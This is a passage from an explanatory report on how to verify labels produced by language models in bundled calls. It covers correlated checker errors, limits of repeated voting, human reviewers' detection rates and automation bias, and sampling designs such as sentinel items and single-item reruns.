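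The models also differed in strictness. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Pairing a strict checker with a lenient one should produce more disagreements to review, though many will be false alarms.

With more than two possible labels, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which also exposes the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong models agree. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options.

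These two measures answer different questions. The overlap measured by Peng and colleagues shows how often models fail on the same check, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had got wrong. A user needs both figures to estimate how many errors a comparison will miss. If q is the share of the first model's errors on which the second model is also wrong, and s is the share of those where both give the same wrong answer, then the comparison misses a share

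q · s

of the first model's errors. With q = 0.28 and s = 0.60, this is 17%. The two numbers come from different tasks and models, so this is only an example.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes were also more alike among models from the same company. A stronger checker makes fewer errors, but those it makes are more likely to match another strong model's. The data are from older models, and the similarity may have changed since.

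Shared mistakes also distort measurements of accuracy. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models. This method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grader marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. An error rate from a second model therefore needs checking against some items with known answers.

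### Why repeating the same check adds little

Running the same checker again removes only errors that vary from run to run. Peng and colleagues had the same model check one criterion at a time, repeated each check, and took the majority answer. On reports, nine votes raised scores by less than one point. On coding records, the effect ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 3.6, and most of the gains came from the first three to five votes.

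The loss was for GPT-OSS-120B, which was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria. The majority vote was therefore wrong on all of those criteria, while a single run would sometimes have been right.

Fox and colleagues found that running a simple checker eight times instead of once raised its score on omissions by an average of only 3.6 points. The checkers gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeated runs, so there was little random variation for the repeats to remove.

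Having a model check its own lists did not help much either. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* had each of four models write ten lists for the same question, then judge every entry in its pooled lists. The ten lists together contained at most 55% of the right answers, and the models were poor at rejecting their own wrong suggestions. The final list was slightly better than a single list for one model and no better for the other three.

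Repeating a check in the same bundle also keeps the same neighbouring items, so errors they cause can recur in every vote, as they do in bundled labelling. But bundled checks may have more random variation for voting to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated verdicts agreed less often in bundled calls than in single calls in seven of eight settings.

Peng and colleagues tested voting only on single-item checks, so the benefit of repeating a bundled check is unknown. Until someone measures it, the money for a second check is probably better spent on a different model that sees each item alone. With a different model and no other items in the call, the second check is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

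### Does shorter reasoning leave less to check?

A checker given only an answer has to solve the problem again to test whether the answer is right. If it is also given the reasoning, it can look for a faulty step, a missing calculation or a conclusion that doesn't match the final answer. Bundled calls usually contain less reasoning per item, so they may give a checker less evidence.

How much this matters depends on what the model leaves out. If it leaves out only repeated checks of an answer it has already found, the checker loses little that it needs, and the shorter trace may be easier to follow. But if the model leaves out steps of the solution, or skips the reasoning altogether as in the exams that Fan and colleagues set, the checker can no longer tell a careful answer from a guess.

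The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had models explain each verdict and a separate model judge whether the explanation supported it. Bundling substantially lowered the share of explanations that supported the verdict for Qwen2.5 3B, while the results for GPT-OSS-20B were mixed. So, at least for a small model, bundling can make an explanation a worse guide to the answer. But these were short explanations written for a reader, not the reasoning a model writes while it solves a problem.

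None of these studies measured whether a checker finds fewer errors when it reads reasoning from a bundled call. It probably does on hard problems, where the missing text is more likely to include necessary steps, but there may be no difference on easy ones.

A program can at least check that the reasoning mentions every item. If the prompt tells the model to name each problem's label when it reaches that problem, as in the study by Li and colleagues, a missing label would be a good reason to resend that item in its own call. A label shows only that the model reached the problem, not that it did enough work to solve it.

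## What do human reviewers catch, and which items should they check?

People who bundle thousands of items often have someone check part of the output. No study appears to have measured how many errors people find in the output of bundled calls. In the closest experiments, doctors reviewed medical reports and summaries that contained known errors, one document at a time.

### How many known errors do reviewers find?

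Gertz and colleagues tested doctors on 200 radiology reports with planted errors. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, the errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. These rates combine all types of error, so they don't show whether omissions were harder to find than insertions. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* cites a study of head scan reports in which doctors caught only 33% to 69% of the factual errors.

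*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for omissions and for hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 summaries written by a language model. They saw the source document beside each summary, highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. About half of the reviews included automatic warnings about likely errors.

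Without warnings, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions on average, but the rate varied widely among the three (70%, 63% and 20%). They removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. The two averages measure different things, because a clinician can rewrite a sentence without noticing that it is false, and one of the three rewrote most summaries from scratch.

The labels for which sentences were omissions came from GPT-5 rather than a person. By those labels, only 15% of the sentences that the clinicians highlighted without warnings were omissions. The clinicians evidently used a different standard for what a summary should contain than the labels reflect, and the detection rate of 50.4% depends on those labels.

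Clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions with warnings and 50.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The warnings marked 56.7% of the omissions, and the published figures imply that clinicians highlighted about two thirds of those. In total, 79.0% of the omissions were highlighted by a clinician, marked by a warning, or both. The warnings did not lead to more complete summaries. When GPT-5 relabelled the edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without warnings.

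There is little direct evidence on whether people find omissions harder to notice than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) on messages to patients, in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. This differs from the results for model checkers, which were much worse at finding omissions.

Surveys of users can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because users report only the errors they notice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI-written summaries of patient records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, but nobody knows how many errors they overlooked.

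Studies of data extraction have a similar problem. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, had Claude models extract data from medical studies and a person verify the results. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* cites an accuracy of 91.0% over 9,341 data elements for AI-assisted extraction. That figure alone does not show how many errors a reviewer catches. A final accuracy of 91% would mean that the review removed 40% of the model's errors if the model got 85% of the elements right by itself, but only 10% if it got 90% right.

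### When the model's answer influences the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, with or without a computer that warned them of problems. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People with the computer missed events when it gave no warning, and they followed its advice even when their training and other instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

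Automation researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed advice commission errors. Both terms describe what the person does. If the shop's model leaves message 4 out of its list of complaints and an employee therefore fails to answer the customer, the omission error is the employee's failure to answer, not the model's omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong advice affects experts. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

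| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Someone checking labels that are wrong 1% of the time sees far fewer wrong suggestions than these radiologists did, and may trust the labels even more.

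Hiding the model's label until the reviewer has labelled the item keeps the label from influencing the reviewer, but it creates more work because people also make mistakes and disagree about borderline items. If a reviewer disagrees with the model as often as the two coders in the tweet study disagreed with each other (6% to 21%), 300 checks would produce 18 to 63 disagreements to resolve, even if the model made only three real errors.

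### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Some of these misses may have been slips, because people who repeatedly answer "no" start to do so automatically. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people still missed many rare targets in simulated luggage X-rays. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that letting people correct their answers did not prevent the misses in harder searches of this kind.

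Checking labels differs from searching pictures, so the exact rates may not apply, but the experiments suggest a remedy. Wolfe and colleagues reduced the misses by giving people short practice sessions with common targets and immediate feedback.

Someone organising a review can do something similar by planting wrong labels among the answers to be checked. This makes errors less rare and measures what share of the planted ones the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer finds 18 of 30 planted errors, or 60%, and three real errors among 300 answers. Dividing three by 0.6 suggests about five real errors, a rate of 1.7% rather than 1%. The estimate is rough and assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The organiser must also record the planted labels and remove them afterwards.

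### Why a reviewer needs to see the input

If the shop's list of complaints contains only message 1, it looks the same whether or not another complaint is missing. A reviewer who sees only the list will therefore object to it equally often in both cases, so their detection rate equals their false-alarm rate, however skilled they are.

Reviewers' own knowledge can help them notice omissions. A doctor, for example, may know that a certain kind of note should mention allergies. Fox and colleagues cite only one study in which physicians worked without the source document, and those physicians found about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. But someone reviewing a list of complaints has no such expectation of what it should contain, because any message might or might not be a complaint.

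So the reviewer also has to check items that the model did not select. In the earlier example, the model listed 20 complaints from 1,000 comments and missed five. A random sample of 300 of the other 980 comments has an 84% chance of containing at least one of the five.

When few items qualify, even a large sample with no complaints in it is weak evidence that the list is complete. If the model missed eight complaints among the 980 comments, a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance of containing none of them. In that case, if all 20 listed complaints are real, the model would have found only 20 of 28, or 71%.

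### How many items to check, and from which bundles

Suppose a model labels every item, and each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A check of n random items finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, the chance is 95%. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong item. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78%, and they need to check about 600 items to get back to 95%. At 25 seconds per item, the speed of the fastest reader in the experiment by Gertz and colleagues, 300 checks take about two hours.

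Errors in bundled calls are often not independent, because a whole call can fail. Suppose a job has 10,000 items in 400 bundles of 25, and every answer in four of the bundles is wrong. That makes 100 wrong answers, an error rate of 1%. A reviewer can check 300 items by reading 12 whole bundles or one item from each of 300 bundles.

With 12 whole bundles, the chance that all of them come from the 396 good ones is

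(388 × 387 × 386 × 385) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) = 0.885,

so the reviewer finds a bad bundle only 11.5% of the time. With one item from each of 300 bundles, the reviewer misses the problem only if all four bad bundles are among the 100 that were not sampled. The chance of this is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) = 0.004,

so the reviewer finds at least one wrong item 99.6% of the time.

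The next table compares the two methods with a third, checking 300 items chosen at random from the whole job. In all three rows, the job has 100 wrong answers and the reviewer recognises every wrong item they check.

| Where the 100 wrong answers are | 12 whole bundles | 300 random items | One item from each of 300 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 answers in 4 bundles | 11.5% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
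| 5 answers in each of 20 bundles | 46.4% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 1 answer in each of 100 bundles | 97.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Spreading the checks over many bundles works well in every row. Reading whole bundles is slightly better when the errors are scattered but much worse when they cluster, and a user rarely knows in advance whether they will cluster.

If the reviewer recognises only half of the wrong items, the 99.6% falls to about 85%. A reviewer who reads whole bundles would almost certainly notice a problem in a bad one, but would still reach a bad one only 11.5% of the time.

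Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of items checked in each bundle, and r is the correlation between errors in the same bundle. The value of r is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the answers in each bundle are either all right or all wrong. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated error rate, compared with a random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of checked items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

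In the first row of the table, r is 1, so reading whole bundles has a design effect of 25, and the 300 items give only as much information as 12 independent ones. In the second row, r is about 0.16 and the design effect is 4.8, so the 300 items give as much information as about 63 independent ones. With one item per bundle, m is 1 and the design effect is 1 for any value of r.

A reviewer who finds an error should read the rest of that bundle, because one wrong item does not show whether the others are also wrong. If the error rate is 1% and the errors are scattered, a reviewer who checks 300 items will find about three errors, and reading the rest of those bundles adds only 72 items.

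Reviewers are more likely to detect shifted answers by checking the last slot in a bundle than a random one. If a skipped item moves every later answer by one place, the answer in the last slot is always misplaced. An answer in a random slot is misplaced only 52% of the time, assuming the skip is equally likely at any point in a bundle of 25. Reviewers should still use random slots to estimate an error rate, because the last slot may be more prone to errors than the others.

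### Three tests that need few or no labels

Human labels are expensive, so it helps to find suspicious bundles before reviewers start reading. To find them, a user can add sentinel items with known answers, repeat some items in new bundles, or rerun a random sample of items one per call.

| Test | Labels needed | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel items | One for each sentinel item | Bundles that failed as a whole | Errors on other items in a bundle that otherwise worked |
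| Repeats in new bundles | None | Answers that depend on the bundle | Errors that recur in every bundle |
| Single-item reruns | None, or only for answers that differ | Consistent differences between bundled and single-item calls | Errors that the model also makes on single items |

In the job with 400 bundles, adding one sentinel item to each bundle increases the number of items by 4% and tests every bundle. The four wholly wrong bundles would all fail. If the model also gets the sentinel wrong in 2% of the good bundles, about eight of those would fail too. The user could then rerun the items in all 12 failed bundles as 300 single-item calls.

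To detect shifts, the sentinel should be in the last slot and have a label that is rare among the real items. If the sentinel's label is "complaint" and the answer that takes its place is also "complaint", the check will miss the shift.

Sentinel items are poor at detecting scattered errors, because if one of the 25 real answers is wrong, the sentinel will usually still be right. Clear-cut sentinels also do not show whether the model has become stricter or more lenient about borderline cases. Adding a sentinel also puts another item in the call, which may change the other answers.

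The known answers for sentinel items have to be correct, which is harder to ensure when the answers are long texts. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public medical datasets against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Short answers that several people agree on are safer.

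**Repeats in new bundles.** If an item's yes-or-no answer changes in a new bundle, at least one of the two answers is wrong. But ordinary flips can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 15% of decisions flip between bundles, which is within the range Xie and Alanwar measured on harm and grading. Among 300 repeated items, there would be about 45 ordinary flips, and the four bad bundles would add only about three more.

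Repeating several items from each bundle makes a bad bundle easier to detect. Repeating three items from each of the 400 bundles, for example, would add 12% to the job. In a wholly wrong bundle, the three answers should nearly all change. In a good bundle, all three would change with probability 0.15³, or 0.3%, if flips are independent, which would give one or two false alarms across the job. False alarms would be more common if bundling tends to shift several answers in the same direction.

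Repeats can't reveal an error that the model makes in every bundle. *Judged in Company* found a consistent difference between bundled and single-item calls, which a user would also miss if they only compared bundled calls with each other.

In **single-item reruns**, the user sends a random sample of items again, each in its own call, and compares the answers. If the instruction is cached at a tenth of the normal price, as in the earlier cost example, 300 single-item calls would add about 13% to the input cost of 10,000 items in bundles of 25. Taking each item from a different bundle keeps the design effect at 1.

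Suppose bundling changes the yes-or-no decisions on 48 of the 300 items, 36 from yes to no and 12 from no to yes. It then lowers the share of yes decisions by 24/300, or 8 percentage points, which the user can calculate without any human labels.

To find out whether bundling also lowered accuracy, a person needs to judge only the 48 items on which the decisions differ. On the other 252, both methods are right or both are wrong, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the single-item call was right on 30 of the 48 and the bundled call on 18, accuracy was 12/300, or 4 percentage points, lower with bundling. The 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points, so this sample would be too small to show that bundling lowered accuracy. With 1,200 reruns, the margin would be about 2.3 points, and a 4-point drop would be clear.

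Some of the differences are ordinary variation between runs, which the user can measure by repeating the single-item calls. The comparison can't detect errors that the model makes with both methods, such as taking a sarcastic "Thanks a lot" for praise. Someone still has to read a random sample of items to find those, including items on which the two methods agree.
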